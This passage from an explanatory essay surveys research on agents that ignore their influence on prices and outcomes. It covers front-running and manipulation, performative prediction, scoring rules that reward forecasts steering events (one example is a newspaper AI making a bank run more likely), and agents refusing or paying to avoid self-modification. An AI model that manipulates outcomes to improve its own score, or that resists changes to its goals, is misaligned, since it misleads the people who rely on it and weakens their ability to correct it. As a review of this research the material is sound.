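This kind of selection, fast or slow, moves wealth from one agent to another without changing how either of them chooses. After seven years the halving agent has almost nothing left, and it would still sell next year's income for 60.

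The household that ends up with the most capital in Becker's model is also a partial agent. The model assumes that every household takes the return on capital as given, which is reasonable when each owns a small share. But by the end a single household may own all the capital, and its saving then determines the return it treats as fixed.

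## Trades against agents that ignore their effect on prices

In Becker's model, one household ends up owning everything, so nobody is left to exploit it. But most markets have other traders, and an agent that ignores its own effect on prices can lose money to them on a single order.

Suppose an asset's price is 100 and each purchase of a unit raises it by 1, so the first unit costs 101, the second 102 and so on. Each sale is made at the current price and then lowers it by 1. A fund values up to 10 units at 105 each. It assumes the price will stay at 100, so it orders all 10. They cost 101 to 110 each, or 1,055 in total, but are worth only 1,050 to the fund.

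Now suppose a trader knows the order is coming. It buys 5 units first, at 101 to 105, for a total of 515. The fund's units then cost 106 to 115. The trader sells its 5 units back at 115 down to 111, for a total of 565.

| | No trader | Trader buys first |
|---|---|---|
| The fund pays | 1,055 | 1,105 |
| The units are worth to the fund | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| The fund loses | 5 | 55 |
| The trader makes | – | 50 |

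This practice is called front-running. All of the trader's profit comes from the fund, because without the fund's order the trader would have sold at prices from 105 down to 101 and made nothing. Each unit the trader buys in advance earns it 10, since the fund's order raises the price by 10 before the trader sells. The trader will therefore buy as many units as it can, unless the fund checks the price again before ordering. If the fund did check, it would see no gain in buying at 105, so the trader would have to stop at 4 units and a profit of 40.

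A full agent in the fund's place would buy 4 units, at prices from 101 to 104, and gain 10. The fund therefore does 15 worse than a full agent would, even if nobody exploits it.

If the fund judges itself by its money, it has been money-pumped, since it would have done better to refuse every trade. But a blind fund doesn't meet Gustafsson's condition that the victim must know the set-up, and it can learn from its bills, which differ from the 1,000 it expected to pay. If it came to expect the average price it actually pays, and nobody traded ahead of it, it would settle on buying 9 units. They would cost 945, exactly what they are worth to the fund, so it would break even and see no further sign of a mistake.

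An indifferent fund knows in advance that it will pay 1,105. If it judges success only by what the units would have cost at the starting price, it doesn't count the extra 105 as a loss, and the trader can keep taking money from it this way.

### When moving the price pays for itself

The trader could profit only because the fund was about to buy. Whether a large trader can profit without a victim like the fund depends on how prices respond to orders. *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes* (Jarrow, 1992) defines a large trader as any investor whose trades change prices, and manipulation as a strategy that makes real wealth at no risk. It shows that such strategies exist under reasonable assumptions about prices, and gives conditions that rule them out.

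Gastineau and Jarrow (1991), in *Large-Trader Impact and Market Regulation*, describe two ways a trader can manipulate prices. The trader can corner the market by buying so much of a stock that short sellers, who have sold borrowed shares and must return them, have to buy from the trader at a very high price. Or the trader can start a price trend and then reverse its trades, which German and Schellhorn (2012), in *A No-Arbitrage Model of Liquidity in Financial Markets involving Brownian Sheets*, describe as front-running one's own trades. Gastineau and Jarrow thought disclosure rules had almost eliminated corners, but that manipulation by trends was very hard to detect. Jarrow (1994) showed in *Derivative Security Markets, Market Manipulation, and Option Pricing Theory* that adding a derivative, such as an option on the stock, can also make manipulation possible where it wasn't before.

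Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), work out which price rules leave no profitable *round trip*, a series of trades in which the total bought equals the total sold. They separate the permanent effect of a trade on the price from its temporary effect. If the permanent effect doesn't change over time but isn't proportional to the size of the trade, a trader who can trade often enough can expect to profit from a round trip.

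Suppose that buying a unit raises the price by 2, that selling one lowers it by 1, and that the trader always deals at the price its own order has just produced. Starting from 100, it buys 4 units at 102, 104, 106 and 108, for 420, and sells them at 107, 106, 105 and 104, for 422. With $m$ units its profit is

$$\frac{m^2}{2} - \frac{3m}{2},$$

which is 2 for 4 units and 35 for 10. The gain from pushing up the price grows with the square of the number of units, while the cost of trading at worse prices grows only in proportion to it.

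A rule that treats purchases and sales alike can fail too. Suppose each trade moves the price by the square root of its size, so one unit moves it by 1 and a block of four moves it by 2. The trader buys 8 units one at a time, for 836 in total, and sells them in two blocks of four, at 106 and 104 per unit, for 840.

Real markets seem to behave somewhat like this. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2014) describes a square-root relation between order size and price movement as universally observed, but its model of the order book reproduces the relation without allowing manipulation. This is consistent with Huberman and Stanzl's result, which requires only the permanent effect to be proportional to order size. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that earlier studies, which had estimated disproportionate permanent effects, may have failed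 to separate permanent from temporary effects or missed changes over time.

Such changes can themselves make manipulation profitable. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at 10 and rises by 1 for each unit bought in the first two periods, while trades in the third don't move it. A trader can buy 5 units at 15 and 5 more at 20, then sell all 10 at 20 for a profit of 25. So a market can be manipulated if it becomes easier to trade in too quickly. Researchers still check new models against this condition, as in *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025).

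These results protect whoever sets the prices, but not the fund, which lost 55 even though its market had a proportional price rule. *Price Manipulation with Positive Feedback Traders* (Ohashi, 2011) shows that most proportional rules fail to prevent manipulation once the market includes trend-followers, who buy more the faster the price has just risen. These traders treat each rise as if their own buying had not contributed to it.

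In Ohashi's example, a speculator buys one unit in the first of eight periods and sells it in the last. The result depends on how much further buying each purchase sets off among the trend-followers:

| Further buying in the next period, per unit bought | Speculator's profit |
|---|---|
| 1.1 units | 3.46 |
| 0.75 units | 0.40 |
| 0.375 units | −0.05 |

This trade is profitable over enough periods whenever the first figure is above one half. Ohashi notes that the dealers who set prices can prevent it if they estimate the trend-followers' future buying accurately enough.

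### Sellers who exploit a learning rule

An agent that learns from its losses, as a fund that loses 55 on an order might, can still be exploited by someone who knows how it learns. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round, such as an advertising slot, to a buyer who learns how much to bid from past results.

The buyer uses a *no-regret* algorithm. Regret is how much more the buyer would have earned by repeating the best single bid in every round. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero over time. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bidding on the search engine Bing fits this description.

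Many standard algorithms of this kind are also *mean-based*, which means they hardly ever choose an option whose total reward so far is clearly below another's. Formally, if $\sigma_{i,t}$ is the total that option $i$ would have earned by round $t$ out of $T$, the algorithm chooses $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever

$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T$$

for some other option $j$, where $\gamma$ becomes negligible as $T$ grows.

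The seller exploits this by giving items away and then overcharging. Suppose there are 1,200 rounds, and the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in a random half of them, 50 cents in a quarter and \$1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the value before it bids, learns separately for each value, and can bid either \$1 or nothing. A \$1 bid wins the item for free in the first 600 rounds and for \$1 after that.

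| Rounds | Price | The buyer bids when its value is | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | free | 25 cents, 50 cents or \$1 | \$0 |
| 601–800 | \$1 | 25 cents, 50 cents or \$1 | about \$200 |
| 801–1,200 | \$1 | 50 cents or \$1 | about \$200 |

When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents in each free round and loses 75 cents in each later one. The total gain from bidding stays positive until round 800, so the buyer keeps bidding until then. When the item is worth 50 cents, the losses use up the gains only at the end of the last round. The seller takes in \$400, while the best fixed price would bring in \$300. By offering more bids, each with its own free and expensive periods, a seller can take nearly all of the \$600 that the items are worth to the buyer. The same scheme works however often each value occurs.

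The seller sets every price before the first round, so no bid changes a later price. But the buyer's learning rule affects the seller's plan, much as an agent's policy in Newcomb's problem affects what the predictor puts in the box. The buyer ignores this effect and won't discover it by comparing bids.

But the no-regret property means that, over the whole run, the buyer can't do noticeably worse than if it had never bid. The seller can take almost everything the buyer would have gained from the trade, but the scheme isn't a money pump, because it can't leave the buyer with a substantial overall loss like the one the trader caused the fund.

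Braverman and colleagues argue that the buyer doesn't know the seller's plan and can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly, so it isn't obvious to the buyer that it should stop paying more than the item is worth.

A different learning rule resists the scheme. In the example, the buyer stops paying \$1 for 25-cent items after round 800 but keeps paying it for 50-cent items. It would have saved about \$50 by treating the 50-cent items like the 25-cent ones. The improved rule makes this comparison, so the buyer has no regret relative to bidding as it would have for items of any lower value. A seller facing this rule can't do noticeably better than by charging the best fixed price, even though the buyer still has no model of the seller.

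Never bidding above its value only partly protects a buyer. The seller can demand 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and then also accept bids of 25 cents. When the item is worth \$1, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents until the end, because that bid has done better over the past rounds. The seller then takes \$350. With other sets of values, the seller's revenue from such a buyer can exceed what a fixed price would bring by any factor.

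*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the main result to several mean-based buyers. This is harder because the seller can extract the full value only if the item goes to the buyer who values it most, so the seller can't give items away carelessly. The seller doesn't need to know exactly which algorithm the buyers use.

In machine learning, *opponent shaping* means choosing actions partly for their effect on what another agent learns. The seller does this in the free rounds, giving up revenue early to teach the buyer a habit that is profitable for the seller later. An agent is vulnerable to this if its learning rule treats its opponent's behaviour as something it can't influence.

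### Two firms that share a market

A firm that ignores its effect on the price can still earn more than a competitor that doesn't. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of $12 - Q$, where $Q$ is their total output. Making $q$ units costs each firm $q^2/2$, the same as it cost the sole seller.

Firm A treats the price as fixed and expands until its next unit would cost as much as it sells for, so $q_A = p$. Firm B counts its own effect on the price but takes A's output as given. It maximises

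$$q_B(12 - q_A - q_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}q_B^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q_B = \frac{12 - q_A}{3}.$$

Both conditions hold when A makes 4.8 units and B makes 2.4.

| | A's and B's units | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count their effect on the price | 3 and 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Only B does | 4.8 and 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 8.64 |
| Neither does | 4 and 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

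A would earn more by counting its effect on the price, whether or not B counts its own. But when B does count its own, A's failure to do so lowers A's profit by only 1.98 and B's by 4.86. A oversupplies the market, B cuts back to support the price, and A sells twice as many units as B at that price.

B can regain a little profit by shaping A's behavior. Suppose A gradually adjusts its output to the current price, and B raises its own output from 2.4 to 3 units. At first the price drops to 4.2 and B's profit falls to 8.1. Then A cuts its output to 4.5 units, the price rises to 4.5, and B's profit rises to 9. A's profit falls to about 10.1, which is still more than B's.

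The same move works against a firm, B, that counts its effect on the price but takes its competitor's output as fixed. If both firms start at 3 units and the competitor moves to 3.43, B will cut back to 2.86. The competitor then earns 13.71 and B earns 12.24. So B also ignores one of its effects, which is how its way of adjusting influences what a competitor chooses to do.

### Why imitation can favour price-taking

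Milton Friedman and other economists argued that natural selection among firms favours those that maximise profit. Blume and Easley point out in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* that profitable firms would simply grow and unprofitable ones shrink if the environment stayed the same, but that prices change as firms change size.

*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) shows that Friedman's claim can fail when firms have market power. Such a firm may depart from profit maximisation in a way that lowers its own chance of survival but harms its competitors more. Schaffer calls this "spiteful" behaviour, although the firm needn't intend any harm. A wheat farmer could not do this, because growing too much wheat would barely move the price and would hurt mainly the farmer.

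For example, suppose each of the two firms needs a profit of 10 a year to stay in business. B earns 8.64 and closes. A earns 11.52 and survives. As the sole seller, A then earns 18 a year without changing its habit, which is more than the 13.5 it would have earned by competing sensibly. But if each firm needs 12 a year, both close because of A's habit.

Imitation can have a similar effect without any firm closing. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) considers identical firms that choose how much to produce and copy whichever firm has done best. In the long run they reach the *Walrasian* outcome, where the price equals the cost of making one more unit, as it would if every firm took the price as given.

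With two firms the reason is easy to see. If they make $a$ and $b$ units, the difference between their profits is

$$(a - b)\left(12 - \tfrac{3}{2}(a + b)\right).$$

So the firm that makes more earns more as long as total output is below 8. Suppose both start at 3 units, earning 13.5 each, and one tries 3.5. Its profit drops to 13.125, but its competitor's drops further, to 12, so the competitor copies it. Further experiments of this kind take both firms to 4 units and a profit of 8 each.

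The firms then keep producing 4 each. If one cuts its output to 3, its profit rises from 8 to 10.5. But its competitor now earns 12, so a firm that copies the more successful one goes back to 4. A firm that tries any other quantity $a$ earns $\tfrac{3}{2}(a-4)^2$ less than its competitor, even if its own profit rises.

The same mechanism defeated the manipulator in the forecasting example. A firm that holds back output raises the price for everyone but bears the cost alone, so its competitor free-rides. The firms end up acting as price-takers, even if none has a false model of the market, because they judge how much to produce by comparing firms that face the same price.

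*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) generalises the result to other games in which the players' choices combine into a total that affects them all, such as drawing on a shared resource or spending money to win a prize. In these games, imitation favours players who treat the total as fixed, even though their own choices are part of it.

The theory depends on the firms having identical costs. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove that if costs differ even slightly, firms that imitate will spend some of their time at every outcome where they all choose the same quantity. A firm with lower costs may earn the most despite its choice of quantity, and others may then copy that choice. For example, suppose both firms make 4 units but one has overheads that are lower by 0.1. If that firm cuts its output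 to 3.8, it will still earn 0.04 more than its competitor, which will then copy the cut.

Apesteguia and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether this fragility matters in practice. The Walrasian outcome still predicted the results well, contrary to their theory. But Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that their subjects were drawn to imitation at first and moved away from it as they kept learning.

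The result also depends on which firms are compared. Suppose investors move money from less profitable markets to more profitable ones, and each market has two firms. The two firms earn 27 in total if both count their effect on the price and 16 if neither does, so this selection favours counting it. Krueger and colleagues' population-based training likewise favoured using such effects among learners that each had their own copy of the environment.

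## Agents that ignore their effect on beliefs and on what they predict

The fund that ignored its effect on the price was easier to exploit than a full agent would have been in its place. With forecasts, the full agent can be easier to exploit. A forecaster that ignores its own influence may break even on every bet, while one that uses its influence offers odds that others can profit from.

### A forecast that changes the odds

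Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability $p$ that a typical small shop will close within the year. Suppliers read the forecast and give shops less credit when it is gloomy, so the true probability of closure is

$$q = 0.1 + 0.6p.$$

The forecaster wants a small squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if a shop closes and $p^2$ if it stays open.

A partial forecaster treats the closure rate as a fact about shops and re-estimates it every year. If it first states 0.5, 40% of shops close, so the next year it states 0.4. Then 34% close, and its forecast keeps falling until it settles at 0.25, where it equals the actual closure rate. The expected squared error there is 0.1875.

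A full forecaster takes its influence into account. Its expected error is $0.1 + 0.4p - 0.2p^2$, which increases as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so it states a probability of 0. The true probability and the expected error both fall to 0.1.

Now suppose both forecasters must also trade a contract that pays 1 if a shop closes, buying or selling at the probability they stated.

| The forecaster | States | True probability | Expected error | Average loss per contract |
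|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores its influence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| uses its influence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The full forecaster gives its contracts away, and one in ten pays out. Using the channel creates the exploitable odds.

If this forecaster cares only about its score, the bets are a drain and it has no reason to stop. If it also cares about money, the bets become another channel that a full agent has to count. Suppose it wants to minimise the sum of its error and its betting losses, and a customer trades one contract per forecast. Stating 0 then costs it 0.2 and stating 0.25 costs it 0.1875, which is less than any other forecast would. So the threat of exploitation leads the full agent to make the same forecast as the partial one. (With fewer than 0.875 contracts per forecast, it would still state 0 and accept the losses for the sake of its score.)

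### Forecasts that can't come true

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability $p$ of a jam on a bridge. If $p$ is below 0.5, drivers take the bridge and a jam has probability 0.9. Otherwise most of them stay away and the probability is 0.1, so no forecast is accurate. Suppose the service also trades, at price $p$, a contract that pays 1 if there is a jam. A bettor can buy the contract when $p$ is below 0.5 and sell it otherwise. The service then loses at least 0.4 per contract on average, unless it can decline to bet.

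Ignoring the channel increases the service's loss here. A service that keeps re-estimating swings between 0.9 and 0.1 and is off by 0.8 every time. *Performative Prediction* gives a version in which the outcome is certain given either forecast, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A service that accounts for its influence forecasts 0.5, which minimizes both its expected error and its loss. This halves what the bettor can take but can't reduce it to zero.

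The loss depends on the sudden jump at 0.5. If the probability of a jam fell smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1 as the forecast rose from 0.49 to 0.51, a service that forecast exactly 0.5 would be correct and break even, but one that forecast 0.51 would still lose 0.41 per contract.

The same problem arises with private beliefs. In 2013 Michael Caie argued that when an agent's *credence* in a claim (its degree of belief) affects whether the claim is true, it can be rational to have credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose the drivers respond only to the traffic service's credence in a jam. If that credence is 0.5, the probability of a jam is 0.1. The most accurate credence in *no* jam is then 0.9, so the two credences add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

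Such a service is open to a Dutch book. A bettor can sell it one contract on a jam and one on no jam for 1.4 in total. Exactly one of them pays 1, so the service is certain to lose 0.4. A service that obeyed the laws of probability would have a credence of 0.5 in each outcome. Nobody could guarantee a profit from it, but it would be off by 0.4 on both contracts and lose 0.8 on average, twice as much as the service that is open to a Dutch book.

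Hilary Greaves, also in 2013, described a case in which using the channel means denying the obvious. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are waiting in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten will come out with probability $1 - x/2$. If Emily is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2, and her expected squared errors add up to at least 2.5. If she is certain that no child is in front of her, all ten come out, and she can predict this perfectly, so her only error is 1, for the child she sees. But she would then give anyone a contract that pays 1 if there is a child in front of her, and lose 1 for certain.

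A partial Emily would treat the ten children's chances as fixed. She would believe in the child she sees, give each of the others a probability of one half, and break even on all her bets. Greaves compared several rules for choosing beliefs and found that a variant of causal decision theory handled most, but not all, of her cases well. Some philosophers conclude from such examples that rational belief isn't about choosing the beliefs with the best consequences. On their view, a rational believer deliberately ignores the effect of beliefs on what they predict, as in Demski's directionality.

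### How much steering can gain

Machine learning researchers have worked out when retraining settles down and how much a model loses by ignoring its influence. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that its use produces, and $\ell$ its loss on a single data point. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

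An optimal model minimises this quantity, while a stable model is one that retraining would leave unchanged.

*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly to the model. Suppose that a change in the parameters moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much, that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and that its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Then retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so $\varepsilon$ must be less than 1. The forecaster of shop closures converges because its $\varepsilon$ is 0.6. Its distance from the stable forecast of 0.25 starts at 0.25, then shrinks to 0.15 and 0.09.

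The stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. In the shop example this bound is 0.6, and the actual distance is 0.25. So ignoring the channel is nearly harmless when the data respond only weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a problem's only stable model can also be its worst model, by an arbitrarily large margin. For example, if the true probability in the shop example is changed to $0.2 + 0.6p$, the partial forecaster settles at 0.5, the only forecast that bettors can't profit from. Its expected error there is 0.25, which is larger than for any other forecast, while forecasting either 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.2.

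An optimal model may exaggerate instead of going to an extreme. Suppose a bank predicts how often two groups of borrowers will default, and charges more interest to the group it considers riskier, which makes that group default more often. The bank predicts default rates of $0.5 + \theta$ and $0.5 - \theta$, and the true rates are $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ and $0.3 - 0.2\theta$. (The formulas come from a coin-flip example in *Performative Prediction*.) The stable model correctly predicts 75% and 25%. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, but the true rates become 77% and 23%. The bank's predictions score slightly better because it has pushed the groups further apart, and the riskier borrowers pay for this through higher interest rates.

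Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can steer people in this way. A firm's *performative power* $P$ is the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by changing its model. If $\theta_{\text{data}}$ is a model trained on existing data and $\theta_O$ is the optimal one, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\text{data}}) - \mathrm{PR}(\theta_O) \le 4LP.$$

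A firm without such power therefore gains nothing by steering and may as well take the data as given. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that does so to a price-taker.

The bound can be very loose, as the later review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* points out. If the shop forecaster currently states 0.25, stating 1 instead would raise the closure rate by 0.45, so the bound on its gain is 1.8, but its actual gain from steering is 0.0875. If its influence were 0.1 instead of 0.6, with 0.25 still the honest forecast, the best forecast would be about 0.22 and would reduce the expected error by less than 0.001 compared with the honest one.

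Competition reduces performative power much as it reduces power over prices. When people divide themselves evenly among many firms, each firm affects only a small share of them. Hardt and colleagues show that the firms then approach the model that would be stable for a monopolist, even though each firm tries to account for its own influence. If the firms collude, they choose the optimal model instead. In another of their models, people adapt their applications to get accepted and always choose the firm that offers them more. Competition between just two firms then reduces the performative power of each to zero.

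When a video platform uses its influence on viewers, the platform is the exploiter. It might recommend addictive videos because hooked viewers are easier to predict and bring in more revenue. Hardt and colleagues call this influence performative power and suggest detecting it from outside by measuring how much viewers' choices change when a platform swaps the items in its top two display slots. The result gives a lower limit on it.

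### Paying a forecaster to be honest

A *scoring rule* scores a forecaster based on its forecast and what then happens. It is *proper* if a forecaster that can't influence the event gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. Squared error is a proper scoring rule. Most of the theory assumes that forecasters can't influence what they forecast, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

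Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once it has made the forecast. With squared error and a true probability of $f(p)$, a small increase in the forecast changes the expected error at the rate

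$$2\,(p - f(p)) + f'(p)\,(1 - 2p).$$

The partial forecaster considers only the term $2(p - f(p))$, which is zero when the forecast is honest. The rest is the reward for steering, which exists because events are easier to predict when their probability is close to 0 or 1. At an honest forecast, this reward disappears only if the forecast is one half or if changing it slightly would have no effect on the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If the function $f$ is drawn at random in a sufficiently smooth way, then with probability 1 no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best score.

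They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.1.

A forecaster's betting losses are a poor guide to how much it steers, because a forecast can be almost accurate and still have greatly changed the event's probability. In an example from one of their proofs, the true probability rises steadily from 0.024 at a forecast of 0 to 0.8 at a forecast of 0.8, and stays at 0.8 for higher forecasts. The only honest forecast is 0.8, with an expected squared error of 0.16. A forecaster that states 0 has an expected squared error of only 0.024 and loses only 0.024 per contract to bettors, even though it has made the event far less likely than the honest forecast would.

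For events with two outcomes, a designer can make steering unprofitable by raising the stakes for accuracy. One such rule gives an expected score of

$$e^{kp}\,\big(1 + k(q - p)\big),$$

where $q$ is the true probability and a higher score is better. With $k = 60$, the full forecaster of shop closures would state 0.275 and the true probability would be 0.265. A larger $k$ brings the two closer together. But with $k = 60$, a small mistake near a probability of two thirds costs about 22,000 times as much as the same mistake near one half. A forecaster trained on this score might be careless about most probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of problem, and that for three outcomes no proper rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can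 reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model of forecasts about two outcomes.

A stop-gradient works without any change to the scoring rule. If the forecaster treats the true probability as fixed each time it revises its forecast, it can only settle at a fixed point, under any strictly proper rule and with any number of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up close to fixed points if each trader is small. A small trader loses by distorting the forecast and has little influence over the event, so it has even less to gain from manipulation than the manipulator that lost to free riders.

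### Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts

Honesty may not settle what to forecast. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the prediction. If it states a probability of $p$, the true probability is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each turn out to be correct. The bank is fairly safe under one of these forecasts and very likely to fail under another, and the forecaster would be honest in either case.

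A partial forecaster that starts below 0.6 and keeps re-estimating drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 drifts up to 0.9. So an outsider who would profit from a run, perhaps by betting against the bank's shares, may only need to push the forecast from 0.55 to 0.65 once, because the forecaster's own updates would then raise it to 0.9. There it would break even on its bets again, and its expected squared error would be 0.09, the same as at 0.1. The forecaster has lost nothing by its own standard, although the depositors bear the cost of the run.

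A full forecaster that cares only about its squared error would choose the forecast with the lowest expected error, which is that a run on the bank is certain. The true probability of a run is then 0.946, which is bad for the bank, and the expected error is 0.054, lower than for any of the honest forecasts.

**The designer of the scoring rule** can choose which fixed point to favour instead. Oesterheld and colleagues note that with two outcomes, a rule that makes forecasts nearly honest will still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. The exponential rule with a large $k$ favours the highest, so it would reward the forecaster for bringing about the run. Applying the same rule to the probability of *no* run would favour the forecast of a 0.1 chance of a run. This helps only if the designer already knows which outcome is better, and a forecaster trained this way still chooses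 its forecast for its effect on the world.

### A price that teaches the seller nothing

An agent's choices also affect what it will later believe, because they determine what evidence it sees. Suppose a seller with no production costs knows that daily demand at price $p$ is either $10 - p$ or $6.4 - 0.4p$. It gives the steeper curve, $10 - p$, a credence of 4/9. Its expected demand is then

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(10 - p) + \tfrac{5}{9}(6.4 - 0.4p) = 8 - \tfrac{2}{3}p,$$

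so the price that earns most today is 6, with expected sales of 4. But the two curves cross at exactly this price. Both predict 4 sales, so selling 4 units tells the seller nothing. Its credence stays at 4/9, and tomorrow it charges 6 again. It earns 24 a day forever, although it could earn 25 a day at a price of 5 if demand is steep, or 25.6 at a price of 8 if demand is flat.

If sales followed the curves exactly, one day at a price of 5 would settle the question. That day would bring in 0.67 less than usual on average, and every later day would bring in 1.33 more. A seller that cares only about today's income is right, by its own standard, not to experiment. A seller that also cares about later income, but plans as if its beliefs would never change, misses a cheap improvement. In either case, somebody else can profit by experimenting. For example, a tenant who pays 24.5 a day to run the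 stall can spend a day experimenting and then take in 25 or 25.6 a day. The seller also gains, so this isn't a money pump.

If sales did not vary randomly, the seller would get stuck only at a credence of exactly 4/9, because any other credence would lead it to a price that reveals the truth. With random variation, it can get stuck at a much wider range of credences. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) considers a seller that quotes a price to one customer at a time and sees only whether the customer buys. There are again two possible demand curves, and the seller always charges the price that maximizes its expected earnings from the next customer.

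In the main example, a customer buys at price $p$ with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, depending on which demand curve is true. The curves cross at a price of 1, so sales at that price don't change the seller's credence in either curve. The seller charges this price when its credence in the flatter curve is two thirds. When both curves are straight lines, its credence can approach such a sticking point but never jump over it. A seller that starts at one half therefore always gets stuck if the flatter curve is true, and gets stuck half the time if the steeper one is. In simulations with 500 customers, the seller lost as much profit as ideal pricing would earn from about 27 customers, and the loss kept growing in proportion to the number of customers.

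Some pairs of curves don't create a trap. In another of their examples, the best price for the next customer jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's credence changes. The seller therefore skips the uninformative price of 0.95 and learns the truth quickly without trying to.

Harrison and colleagues also tested two small changes to the stuck seller's rule. One forbids prices close to the uninformative price, and the other makes the seller try a different price whenever its credence comes close to the value at which it would stop learning. Either change keeps the total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers come. In simulations with well-chosen settings, the seller that experimented lost only about four customers' worth of profit over 2,000 customers, without having to calculate how much the information would be worth later.

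McLennan showed in 1984 that even a seller that does make this calculation, planning optimally and discounting future profits, can with positive probability settle on the uninformative price forever. So an observer who sees a seller stuck at such a price can't tell whether it ignores its effect on its own beliefs or has judged that learning more isn't worth the cost.

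## Whether an agent would choose to start using the channel

A seller stuck at an uninformative price would earn more under a slightly different rule, but it may have no reason to adopt one. Suppose the sole seller from the earlier examples, a partial agent that takes the going price of 6 as given, could install an upgrade that makes it count its effect on the price. It would then sell 4 units instead of 6, and its profit would rise from 18 to 24. Whether it would choose the upgrade depends on why it has been ignoring that effect.

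| Why the seller ignores its effect on the price | Payoff it expects now | Payoff it expects after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Its values leave out whatever it gains by moving the price | 18 | 16 |
| It has a false model in which the price stays at 6 | 18 | 16 |
| It cares about profit and knows the demand curve, but its rule of choice holds the price fixed | 18 | 24 |

The figure of 16 is the profit that 4 units would earn at a price of 6, after production costs of 8. So two of the sellers refuse the upgrade and would pay up to 2 to avoid it. Showing them the demand curve would change the mind of the seller with the false model, but not of the seller that doesn't value the gain. The seller with the faulty rule would pay up to 6 for the upgrade if it judges the upgrade by its profits rather than by the rule it uses to decide how much to sell.

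### When the agent's values leave the channel out

The first seller in the table would pay to stay as it is, because it counts the cost of the upgrade but not the benefit.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an ordinary action, and the policy $\pi'$ that will make its next choice. Only its own preferences stop it from rewriting itself. A *realistic* agent values a step at

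$$E\big[u + \gamma V^{\pi'}\big],$$

where $u$ is the utility it gets now and $\gamma$ is its discount factor. $V^{\pi'}$ is the utility it expects later if the new policy takes over, measured by its present utility function. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by the original utility function, in all the situations that actually arise. "Profit recalculated at a price of 6" is a perfectly good utility function, so the result covers the seller. The theorem does assume that the agent knows what each modification would do.

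Everitt and colleagues also describe an *ignorant* agent, which values a step at

$$E\big[u + \gamma V^{\pi}\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that it follows now. The new policy $\pi'$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent is indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it with any other. Suppose it earns 10 a day, has a discount factor of 0.9, and somebody offers it a cent to install a program that does nothing. The ignorant agent accepts. A realistic agent would want more than 90, because that is what its future earnings are worth to it today.

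The channel the ignorant agent leaves out is its influence over its own later choices. It may leave this out because it doesn't know it can modify itself. But Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still choose by the ignorant formula.

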